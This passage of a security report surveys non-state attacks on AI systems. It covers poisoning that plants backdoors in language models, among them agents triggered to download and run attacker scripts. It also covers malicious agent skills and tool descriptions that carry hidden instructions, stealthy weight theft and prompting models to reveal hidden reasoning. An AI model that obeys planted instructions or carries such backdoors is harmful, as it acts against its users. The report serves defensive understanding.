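The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training. Gibberish output is a nuisance, but it wouldn't help an attacker steal anything. In smaller experiments, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. One experiment gave a partly trained model a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor. In another experiment, the researchers poisoned the fine-tuning data so that a model obeyed harmful requests containing the trigger.

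The study left open whether its findings hold for leading models, which are probably many times larger than the largest model tested, at 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant, or whether more complicated behaviour would take more documents.

### Would the poison get in, and would it last?

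The experiment also took for granted that the documents would reach the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of this for text that an attacker posts in the comment sections of other people's websites. They found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of the pages they sampled from a large public archive of the web. Simulated comments survived the conversion to plain text 71.9 per cent of the time, and 5.5 per cent of the remaining pages passed the quality filters of an openly published dataset. The overall chance is the product of the three:

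0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13 per cent

An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the final dataset. By the same figures, only about 6,500 of those pages would have a comment section, and a program could do the posting.

The estimate may be too high, because the researchers never posted on real sites and couldn't tell how many would have blocked an automated comment. AI companies may also filter more strictly. This result shouldn't simply be combined with the 250 documents, because some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the kind of gibberish that Souly and colleagues used, but about two-thirds of the poison that made ordinary-sounding false claims survived.

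Such claims had a lasting effect only on very small models. Graf and colleagues planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1 per cent of its training data poisoned, a 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the attacker's choice 71.5 per cent of the time, compared with 52.5 per cent for a clean model. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced the gap from 19 percentage points to less than 3.

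Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since shown, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, that a more dangerous behaviour can survive later training. They trained three models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that type commands. The backdoor was designed to make the agent download a script from the attacker's address and run it. One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear on a target's computers without the attacker planting it. The attack was stronger in larger models. The largest ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of test prompts, compared with 13.1 per cent for the smallest.

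Poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, for instance in a note about a software update, worked far better than sample conversations in which an assistant obeyed it. With sample conversations, the largest model's rate was only 3.2 per cent. This may partly explain why the effect faded for Graf and colleagues, who planted questions and answers.

However, the 92.7 per cent result required about 500,000 poisoned documents. The researchers tested 2,500 documents only with a second trigger, a rare string of characters that had been much weaker from the start. In that test, which used a single training run, the agent ran the command on 1.4 per cent of prompts. No one has shown that 250 documents can make an agent run an attacker's commands.

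Clean training also removes some backdoors. Hu and colleagues found that preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, had almost no effect on their backdoor. But in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the same kind of training deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. So neither developers nor attackers can count on what later training will do to a backdoor.

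### Skills and tool servers

Attackers can also reach users through agent skills, without poisoned data or a model file. A skill is a folder of plain-language instructions, sometimes with small programs. The agent reads the instructions when a task seems to call for them, and any programs run with the user's privileges. Anthropic introduced skills in its coding agent, Claude Code, in October 2025, and within about three months public registries listed more than 98,000.

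*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 98,380 agent skills collected from two registries in January 2026. A search for suspicious patterns narrowed these to 4,287, which the researchers ran in isolated environments stocked with fake credentials. Of these, 762 did something questionable, and a manual review confirmed 157 as malicious. One posed as a calculator but gave the attacker control of the user's machine. Some skills stole data through their programs, as a malicious package would, while others used their written instructions to make the agent act against its user. A single attacker who imitated well-known brands was responsible for 54.1 per cent of the malicious skills. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

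The worst-affected registry appears to be ClawHub, which serves the agent OpenClaw. According to *SKILLLITE* (2026), which cites Cisco, attackers planted more than 800 malicious skills there, roughly 20 per cent of the registry, which implies a total of about 4,000. ClawHub had more than 18,000 skills by 9 March 2026, so the percentage probably dates from when the registry was much smaller. *MalSkillBench* (2026) analyses 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and traces them to a few large campaigns, mostly with familiar aims such as stealing credentials. *SKILLLITE* also mentions a skill called "DeepSeek-Claw", which tricked developers and their agents into carrying out malicious installation steps. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, summarised that case in June 2026.

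Scanners raise far too many alarms about skills, as they do about model files. ClawHub's own checks labelled 46.8 per cent of its skills as suspicious, and those of two other marketplaces labelled 23 and 6 per cent. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gathered 238,180 skills and examined 2,887 cases in which a scanner had flagged a skill from a GitHub project. Only 15 cases (0.52 per cent) still looked suspicious after they checked whether the skill's behaviour made sense as part of that project. A skill that manages servers, for example, has good reason to run commands and handle passwords. Legitimate security tools can also trigger alarms. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) scanned 134,934 skills and separated 82 that hid their malicious purpose from openly offensive tools that professional testers use.

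The 0.52 per cent figure is weak evidence that ClawHub is safe. Holzbauer and colleagues could check only skills with a GitHub project behind them. ClawHub, which has had the largest known campaigns, hosts its skills itself, so it is probably underrepresented. An attacker could also build a convincing project around a malicious skill. *MalSkills* (2026) reports a much higher hit rate from a more selective scanner. Of the 620 skills the scanner flagged across seven registries, reviewers confirmed 400 as malicious.

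Holzbauer and colleagues also found that a harmless skill can become dangerous later. Some marketplaces link to skills on GitHub instead of hosting them, and an attacker may be able to take over an address that the original owner has abandoned. Seven projects were open to this kind of takeover. They contained 121 skills, one of which had more than 1,000 installations.

Agents can also use tool servers, which offer functions such as searching a database. Most of these servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. The server sends the agent a description of each tool, and Yang and colleagues explain that the model treats this description as trustworthy. A malicious server can therefore hide instructions in it. It can also send a harmless description at first and change it after the user approves the tool. The server may run on someone else's computer,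 where the user can't inspect it. The surveys of skills don't cover tool servers, so they don't show how common malicious servers are.

### Packages that models invent

A coding model can endanger its user even if no one has tampered with it, because models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register the invented name and wait for someone to install it. According to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026), Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term "slopsquatting" for this attack.

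In an earlier study of 16 models, described in *PackMonitor* (2026), 19.7 per cent of the recommended packages did not exist. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the test on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and found rates of 3.6 to 5.0 per cent. The improvement comes mainly from openly available models catching up with commercial ones, which had already averaged 5.2 per cent in the earlier study. Newer models have come out since, and the rate also depends on the prompt. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested models that run on a developer's own computer and found rates of up to 10 per cent on routine tasks, but 40 to 73 per cent on prompts designed to provoke invented names.

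Churilov also checked whether anyone registers the names. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 (about 1 per cent) had become real packages within roughly six months. One of those contained malware, and Churilov didn't inspect the contents of 22 others. A list of 104 of the names had accidentally been public for most of that time, but people registered those names no more often than the rest. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect, but attackers evidently didn't rush to use the list.

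Even the one malicious package may have had nothing to do with AI. Criminals have long registered misspellings of popular packages, and more than half of the 104 listed names differ by one character from the name of a real package. At least 23 names the models suggested had hosted malware before the test. An agent could avoid most invented names by checking that a package exists before installing it, but that check fails once an attacker registers the name.

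### What attackers have been caught doing

Malicious model files and agent skills have appeared on public sites where anyone could install them. The uploaders are mostly unknown, but even an attacker in the lowest or second-lowest of RAND's grades could upload a file under a false name. The evidence is much stronger for skills than for model files. Hundreds of malicious skills were confirmed in a few months, while most of the malicious model files found may be demonstrations. As with tampered packages, counts of files and downloads don't show how many people lost anything.

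The poisoning results all come from experiments. The most obvious explanation is that poisoning suits criminals badly. A thief who uploads a malicious skill may get someone's passwords the same day, but someone who poisons web pages has to wait months for a developer to collect the text, train a model and release it, and has little control over which developer does so.

But investigators would also be much less likely to notice poisoning than hostile code, which has to do something on the victim's computer that monitoring tools can record. A backdoored model gives no sign until the trigger appears, and the developer may never learn what the trigger is. So although the TrojAI programme found no coordinated attacks in widely used models, that is only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

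## Have non-state attackers stolen AI models?

Criminals have stolen AI models, though an owner may not notice a theft because the original still works. The known victims are mostly ordinary businesses with specialised models of their own, not developers of frontier models (the most capable ones). Rival companies do try to copy frontier models, mainly by asking them up to millions of questions and training on the answers.

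### The public record

The International AI Safety Report 2026 reports no known, publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. Whether that is right depends on what counts as theft and as confirmation, because some weights had leaked by then. In October 2022 an intruder got into the code repositories of NovelAI, a company that sells AI-generated stories and pictures. NovelAI confirmed that it had lost source code, and files that users recognised as its image model were soon circulating online. Two other leaks required no break-in, because the companies had already given the weights to outsiders. The weights of Meta's LLaMA model appeared on a file-sharing network in March 2023, after Meta had shared them with selected researchers. In early 2024 Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of a customer had leaked one of the company's older models.

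The cases in Google Threat Intelligence Group's report of 8 September 2026 involved extortion. In one, a group threatened to release a healthcare organisation's drug research and proprietary model. The organisation also lost company data and AI research data, according to ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている*, a Japanese article on the report. In the second, attackers took source code, prompts, agent skills, model scripts and secrets from a company that generates media with AI, according to Mitchell (2026), *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that the quarter's extortion victims were in technology, healthcare, pharmaceuticals, media and entertainment, in North America and Europe. It also mentions a Chinese state group that spied on AI research.

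Only the healthcare case clearly involved a model. Model scripts are programs for working with a model, and a thief who has them may still lack the weights. Even in the healthcare case, press accounts don't give the model's size and mention only a "model", which could mean the weights, the code around them or both. It was probably a specialised system that nobody could sell as a substitute for Claude or Gemini. It could still be worth a ransom, because a company that trained a model on its own drug research does not want competitors to have it.

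Paubox's *FulcrumSec leaks Novo Nordisk's alleged AI and ML ecosystem* reports that another extortion group, FulcrumSec, published what it presented as the Danish drug maker's AI and machine-learning material. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, says the group emerged in about September 2025, usually gets in through exposed credentials, unpatched applications or misconfigured storage, and claims 25 victims. The case resembles Google's healthcare case, but not enough to show that they are the same theft. In October 2026 the intruders at Fireworks also gained access to datasets and, by one account, to partly built models.

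As far as the public accounts show, none of these 2026 cases involved the weights of a frontier model. This is only moderately reassuring, because public cases probably overrepresent thefts for ransom. An extortionist has to reveal a theft to collect a ransom, while a thief who wanted to use the model would keep quiet.

### What a thief of weights needs

A thief who wants a working copy of a model needs access to the unencrypted weights, a way to move them out, enough computers to run them, and software that implements the model's architecture, which may also be proprietary. Companies can encrypt weights in storage, but chips normally calculate with unencrypted numbers, so a server running a model usually has a readable copy in memory.

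To see how long the transfer takes, suppose a model has a trillion parameters, as its individual weights are often called, and stores each in two bytes:

1 trillion parameters × 2 bytes = 2 TB

Over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, the transfer takes:

2 TB × 8 bits per byte ÷ 1 gigabit per second = 16,000 seconds ≈ 4.4 hours

Data centres have much faster connections than that, so speed alone would not stop anyone. The thief's problem is that 2 TB of unexpected traffic may set off an alarm. A cautious thief might send only 100 GB a day:

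2,000 GB ÷ 100 GB per day = 20 days

A slow transfer gives the company more time to discover the break-in. The company that UNC6426 attacked noticed after three days, by which time this thief would have copied 300 GB, or 15 per cent of the file. That portion would be worth far less than 15 per cent of the model's full value, because the layers only work together.

Running the model is the easiest of the three for a criminal. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 GB of memory, so 25 of them would have barely enough to hold the weights, and the thief would need a few more to process requests. A gang could rent that many or run them on a victim's account, like the intruder who applied for more Nvidia chips.

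### How far could a thief shrink the file?

Companies commonly compress the models they run to a half or a quarter of their original size, but they can't go much further because the compressed model has to stay fast and accurate. A thief can compress the weights much further and repair the damage later with extra training. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested how much smaller the file could get.

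Brown and colleagues got their clearest result with Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. They reduced its weights from 16 bits each to an average of 1.15, then trained the restored model on a billion tokens. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 per cent. They call this 16-fold compression, though 16 ÷ 1.15 is about 14. At about 28-fold compression, the score dropped to 48.4 per cent.

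A larger model, Qwen2-7B, did worse. It scored 70.5 per cent before compression, 61.2 at 7-fold compression and 48.5 at about 11-fold, where it had lost nearly half of its lead over random guessing. The researchers repaired it with only 50 million tokens, a twentieth of what they used for the smaller model, so the weaker repair may explain the result better than its size does. At 5-fold compression, their method was no better on this model than an existing method.

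The study also suggests that compression of 100-fold or more may be possible, because the compressed weights of Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, stayed close to the originals even at 160-fold. But the researchers did not run full evaluations of that model, and similar weights don't prove that it would still answer well.

These factors would change the trillion-parameter example as follows:

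| Compression | File size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 100 GB per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 20 days |
| 4-fold, already in commercial use | 500 GB | 1.1 hours | 5 days |
| 14-fold, shown on one small model | 143 GB | 19 minutes | 1.4 days |
| 160-fold, suggested but not tested on tasks | 12.5 GB | 100 seconds | 3 hours |

At 14-fold compression, the cautious thief would finish well before the third day, which makes the theft easier to hide. But the thief would also need more computers to train the damaged model, because training it takes several times as much memory as running it.

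In the study's threat model, stealing the weights is much harder than it would be over a 1-gigabit connection. The attacker has already broken into a server running a 1.8-trillion-parameter model and can read the unencrypted weights, but cannot physically remove a disk. The company inspects all outgoing traffic, so the attacker has to hide pieces of the weights in the model's answers to as many as 200,000 fake accounts. At most a tenth of each answer can be hidden data. The company has a 0.1 per cent chance of catching the attacker each day.

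Suppose each account receives ten pages of text and one image a day. The uncompressed weights come to 28.8 trillion bits, and each account receives about 12.24 million bits a day:

28.8 trillion ÷ (12.24 million × 200,000 × 0.1) ≈ 118 days

With a 0.1 per cent chance of detection each day, the attacker would have an 89 per cent chance of completing the 118-day theft undetected. With 32-fold compression, the theft would take less than four days and almost always succeed. If the model produced only text, the uncompressed theft would take 6,000 days (more than 16 years) and have about a 0.2 per cent chance of success. Compression would cut that to 188 days and raise the chance of success to 83 per cent. By these figures, compression helps the thief most when the company lets little data out.

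The percentages depend heavily on an assumed 0.1 per cent daily chance of detection, which stays the same however much the attacker does. The calculation also leaves out the computing needed for compression on the victim's machines, which someone might notice. The 32-fold factor is beyond what the experiments showed to be nearly harmless. The researchers have in mind an advanced persistent threat, a skilled intruder who stays hidden for a long time and usually works for a state. A criminal gang that got into a poorly monitored server would face fewer obstacles.

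Brown and colleagues also tested three defences. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress. They also tried changing the weights at regular intervals without altering the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. They found a way around this for a single layer, although recovering a whole model seemed much harder. They prefer the third defence, a forensic watermark hidden in the weights that records where and when a copy originated. It takes a tenth of a second to compute and survived further training on 1.2 million tokens, roughly an eight-hundredth of what their simulated thief used to repair a compressed model. They did not test deliberate attempts to remove the watermark. A watermark can help a company trace a theft but cannot prevent one, while limits on outbound traffic would slow the transfer.

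### What employees take with them

Employees can do damage by taking know-how, which requires moving much less data than taking model weights. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In 2022 and 2023, Ding had copied thousands of pages to a personal account. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer. During that time, he was in talks to join one Chinese technology company and then started founding another. According to the 2024 indictment, he pasted the material into a notes program on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDF files, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

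The charges concerned chips, servers and software, not model weights. Ding's case is also close to the boundary between state and non-state attackers. To prove economic espionage under American law, prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that the government ordered it. An engineer who steals to start a company can therefore be guilty of economic espionage and still be a non-state attacker.

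Other insider cases are disputes between AI companies. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files before leaving for OpenAI. The next month it sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI staff to get xAI's secrets. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the first version of the suit against OpenAI because xAI had not described any misconduct by OpenAI itself. A company can legally hire a rival's engineers, who bring their experience with them. To win, the former employer generally has to show that the new one obtained or used particular secrets, which is much harder than showing that an employee copied files.

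### Copying a model by questioning it

A company with no access to a rival's weights or staff can still train its own model on the answers of the rival's model, a technique called distillation. Most of what is known about it comes from the companies whose models were the targets. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000, about 1 per cent of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

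The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much a company learned from them. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, which can help train another model, and write out step by step the reasoning behind finished answers. MiniMax wanted examples of coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

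All three leading American developers made later disclosures. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports OpenAI's figures for July 2026 and a September report in which Anthropic accused Moonshot of using fraudulent accounts to send customers' requests to Anthropic. Google's largest figure, more than 100 million prompts, comes from its own September report.

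| Target | What the developer counted | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, three campaigns disclosed in February 2026 | Over 16 million exchanges | About 24,000 | About 670 |
| Claude, ten days of requests from Moonshot | Almost 300,000 requests | 5,380 | About 56 |
| OpenAI's models, 24 and 25 July 2026 | 16,000 requests that fitted an extraction pattern | Over 4,000 | About 4 |
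| Gemini, the largest campaigns disclosed in September 2026 | Over 100 million prompts | Thousands | – |

Developers struggle to spot these campaigns partly because an average of 56 requests in ten days is fewer than many ordinary users make. Anthropic says it recognised the February campaigns by patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and tens of thousands of near-identical prompts.

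The figures in the table measure different things, so they can't show which model people copy most. They don't show a clear trend either. In February, Google described a campaign of just over 100,000 prompts, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. The September figure is a thousand times higher, but it covers images, sound and video as well as text, and Google may have become better at linking accounts.

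Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers there used proxy services that resell access, similar to the reseller gateways that LLMjackers supply. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security, an American publication on law and policy. But the three campaigns together used only about an eighth of the 200,000 accounts that Brown and colleagues assume a weight thief could use.

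Copiers particularly want the reasoning a model produces before its final answer, which developers hide because it is so useful for training. OpenAI sends this reasoning encrypted to the customer's software, which returns it with the next request so that the model can carry on. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says the operators got the models to reproduce the hidden text in readable form, without breaking the encryption. Independent researchers had found related weaknesses in the products of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and their attacks stopped working after they reported the weaknesses. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* adds that OpenAI linked similar prompts to more than 15,000 users and had stopped the campaign by 28 July.

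OpenAI attributed a core cluster of this activity to people associated with Moonshot, but *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence. Anthropic was more specific in its February post, saying that data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, though outsiders cannot check this either.

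It is even less clear how much the copiers gained. OpenAI counted attempts but did not say how many succeeded. Brown and colleagues, summarising earlier research, say that models trained only on another model's answers typically do much worse than the original. Anthropic says the Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but it gives no measurements and uses the claim to argue for chip export controls, which it has long supported. In July 2026 Moonshot denied that its Kimi K3 model was the product of distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said then that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models.

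People who copy AI models evidently still find it worth the effort. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven kinds of misuse over about eight months, and the only case involving the company's most capable classes of model was distillation. In December, The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported that Chinese developers were turning to Gemini because Anthropic and OpenAI had made their models harder to copy.

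### Theft, breach of terms or competition?

Google uses the strongest language about distillation. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group called it a method of intellectual property theft, and Google's *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026) described it as "a type of corporate espionage". Anthropic also calls the campaigns illicit, but its specific accusation is that they broke its terms of service and regional restrictions. It acknowledges that distillation is a legitimate technique, which developers routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models.

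The American government treats distillation as a conflict with China. A White House memo of April 2026, which ASIS International quotes, described "coordinated campaigns" that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts. In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned about distillation by six companies, including the three that Anthropic had named. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 9 September that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a widely used, neutral technique. But the copiers Google found were spread around the world, and they were non-state attackers unless a government directed them.

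Some commentators have little sympathy for the developers. The Decoder is openly amused that Google and OpenAI complain about data theft, when writers and artists have accused AI companies of the same thing for years. The comparison is partly fair, because the developers trained their models on other people's work without asking each author. But it doesn't settle whether distillation is lawful, and a developer's own copying would not entitle a rival to open thousands of accounts under false names.

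Whether copying a model by training on its answers counts as theft probably depends more on how the copier got access than on the training itself. American trade secret law generally lets people work out how a lawfully obtained product functions, but it forbids them to obtain secrets through misrepresentation. A customer who uses a real name, pays the full price and trains a model on the answers may only be breaking a contract. The case against someone who uses false identities to extract hidden reasoning is stronger, because the developer deliberately kept that reasoning secret. Google also found copiers using compromised credentials, and the owners of those accounts are victims of theft even if a court decides that the model was not stolen.

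## Can non-state attackers exploit shared servers, chips and data centres?

AI servers are often shared, because they are expensive and a cloud provider earns more from one when several customers use it. A customer who broke through the barriers between them could read or damage the others' models without stealing a credential. Attacks on chips and data centres often need physical access, which is harder to get than a leaked password, but some cost very little.

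### Neighbours on one machine

Cloud providers mostly separate customers with virtual machines or containers. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, with its own operating system. A container is a lighter package that holds a program and the files it needs, and all the containers on a machine share the core of one operating system. This makes containers quick to start, but also easier to escape from than virtual machines, because a mistake in the shared software can let a program reach the host machine.

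Nvidia makes most of the world's AI chips, and its Container Toolkit connects containers to them. In May 2025, researchers at Wiz reported a flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that the toolkit runs a helper program on the host with full privileges. The helper accepted settings from the customer's container, including one that can make a program load extra code. A customer could therefore run their own code inside the helper, outside the container, and take control of the host. They could then read or alter the data and models of everyone else on the machine.

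An attacker needed only an ordinary account with a service that runs customers' containers on shared machines. Professional researchers found the flaw, and once they had published it, using it took much less skill than finding it had. Nvidia released a fix on 15 July and Wiz published its explanation two days later, so providers that were slow to update were soon exposed to anyone who could follow the explanation. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity. Companies with their own machines were also at risk, because an employee might run a container that an attacker had tampered with.

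MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), the public record of the flaw, includes a CISA assessment that lists no exploitation. But CISA made that assessment on 18 July 2025, the day after Wiz published its explanation, so it is almost no evidence of whether attackers exploited the flaw later.

Researchers keep finding flaws like this. Wiz had found another in the toolkit in 2024, and had used similar flaws to reach customers' data at two cloud services, Replicate and DigitalOcean. In November 2025 the maintainers of runC, a program that starts containers in many cloud systems, disclosed three more that researchers had found.

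Criminals have also exposed many customers at once by gaining access to a credential that works across customers, which makes the barriers between them of little use. The intruder at the hosting company Railway, for example, reached a credential that could decrypt many customers' secrets.

### Flaws that customers never hear about

CVE-2025-23266 is an identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system, which labels publicly known flaws so that everyone can tell which one a warning refers to. This works well for software like the toolkit, because the companies that run it need to know to install the fix.

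Public tracking of security flaws works much less well for flaws inside a cloud service, which the provider can fix for all its customers at once. The Atlantic Council (2026), an American think tank, found that providers do not comprehensively disclose flaws that require no action from customers. Microsoft and Google promised in 2024 to issue identifiers for critical flaws of this kind, but each company decides for itself which flaws are critical. A flaw without an identifier can't appear in the catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, which is kept by the American cybersecurity agency CISA. That catalogue had 1,551 entries in March 2026, out of about 339,000 flaws in the American national database.

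Customers may need to know about a flaw even after the provider has fixed it. If someone used the flaw before the fix, customers may have to replace their credentials and check whether anyone copied or altered their models.

The Atlantic Council also found that nobody systematically checks whether a flaw in one provider's cloud exists in the others, although rival services often rely on the same free software. A volunteer database backed by Wiz collects known cloud flaws, but providers don't have to contribute. Large providers pay outsiders to report flaws, and Google paid about $3.6 million in a year through its cloud programme. These programmes get flaws fixed, but the providers have no duty to publish the results. The Atlantic Council thinks newer providers specialising in AI may have less mature security than the big ones.

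The Atlantic Council is mainly concerned with attacks by states, but criminals can use the same flaws. Its brief doesn't estimate how many flaws go undisclosed, which would be hard for any outsider to do.

### Keeping the operator out

Even if customers on a shared machine were perfectly isolated from each other, administrators at the company that runs it could copy a model's unencrypted weights from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by keeping data in memory encrypted with keys that the company's software never has.

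The customer also needs proof that the protection is on. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a process called attestation provides it. When the protected system starts, the hardware produces a signed report of the software it has loaded, and the customer can trace the signature back to the chip's manufacturer. An AI company could require a valid report before it sends its weights to a rented server.

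Nvidia's newer graphics chips have a confidential mode that depends on the server's main processor, made by Intel or AMD. *C8s* (2026) notes that the processor is the trust anchor for attestation. An attacker who can forge the processor's attestation report therefore undermines the customer's basis for trusting the whole machine, without breaking into the graphics chip.

In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 industry leaders, officials and researchers ranked measures by how much they would do for AI security. Using confidential computing to protect weights, code and data came fourth.

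### Reading encrypted memory for under $1,000

In 2025, researchers defeated confidential computing in three experiments. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server's memory and its processor, where it can observe or alter the signals.

| Experiment | Cost of equipment | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Limited physical access to the server's motherboard | Read protected data on Intel and AMD servers, and on Intel also changed it |
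| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Physical access to the server | Extracted an Intel attestation key in 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Extracted attestation keys from newer Intel servers and a signing key from an AMD one |

The Belgian university KU Leuven, which developed the Battering RAM attack with the University of Birmingham, says a data centre maintenance worker could carry it out without leaving a trace. The attack uses a board that misdirects memory requests so that two addresses lead to the same place. The attacker can then reach protected data through an address that looks harmless.

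WireTap and TEE.fail only watched the traffic. They exploited deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. An observer can gradually build a dictionary of encrypted values and what they stand for, without learning the encryption key.

SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the WireTap team built its interposer from second-hand electronics. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* gives the figure of 45 minutes. WireTap worked on an older type of memory, and TEE.fail extended the method to the type used in current servers.

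Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe in *TEE.fail* (2026) how they obtained the attestation key. When an Intel processor signs a report, it looks up values in a table, and the order of the lookups depends on the secret key. The researchers matched the encrypted values they saw against their dictionary and worked out the key from a single signature. They could then sign false reports on any computer. They also presented the attestation of an Nvidia chip in a different machine as their own, and ran unprotected AI software that passed the customer's checks. A customer who relied on those checks might have sent them a model, even though they hadn't broken the Nvidia chip.

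Earlier researchers had estimated that such equipment cost around $170,000, which would have ruled out most criminals. Chuang and colleagues say that hobbyists could build their version with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. That is probably true of the board, but it is optimistic about the full attack, because the team also had to modify the operating system and work out how Intel assigns addresses to memory modules. A hobbyist would depend on the researchers' published methods.

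The manufacturers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel responded to the first two experiments by saying that its encryption does not cover physical attacks, as it had stated in 2021, and that it would not issue a CVE identifier. It repeated that position in *TEE.fail* (2025). But Intel pointed out that an optional mode on newer processors gives some protection against attacks like Battering RAM. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it planned no mitigation, for the same reason. According to Wombatech (2025), Nvidia also excludes physical attacks.

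This is a fair defence of the engineering, but a weaker defence of how the industry sells the technology. Cloud customers buy confidential computing largely so that they don't have to trust the operator, who also has physical access to the machine. With physical attacks excluded, the technology still protects customers from a remote intruder or a curious administrator, but not from a technician with an interposer.

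The problem will also last, because Intel has indicated that an update can't fix the encryption on existing processors. Intel's earlier technology for PCs did not use deterministic encryption, but it could protect only 512 MB of memory, while the server version can protect up to 1 TB.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that machines in tightly guarded data centres resist these attacks better. The most likely non-state attackers are therefore insiders, such as employees and maintenance contractors, or a dishonest hosting company that attacks its own customers. RAND grades insiders as OC3.

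### Flipping bits in graphics memory

Some attacks on hardware don't require physical access. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, and repeatedly reading one row of cells can drain charge from neighbouring rows until a bit flips from 0 to 1 or back. Researchers have known about this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first paper to demonstrate it on an Nvidia graphics card.

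In this scenario, the attacker and the victim rent time on the same A6000 graphics card. The card switches between customers every quarter of a second, but each customer's data can stay in memory between turns. The attacker first searches their own memory for cells that flip easily, then frees that memory so that the victim's model moves into it. Finally, the attacker reads the neighbouring rows of memory repeatedly until a bit in the model flips.

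The researchers found only eight bits that they could flip, but one was enough to ruin a model. The models stored each weight in 16 bits, five of which set its size as a power of two. The highest of those five is worth 16, so changing it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. For a typical small weight:

0.01 × 65,536 ≈ 655

One such weight overwhelms the values around it. The accuracy of one image-recognition model fell from 80 per cent to less than 0.5 per cent. The researchers couldn't choose which weight they hit, so they made 50 attempts on each model, which took about half an hour. With the bit that worked best, eight attempts were usually enough.

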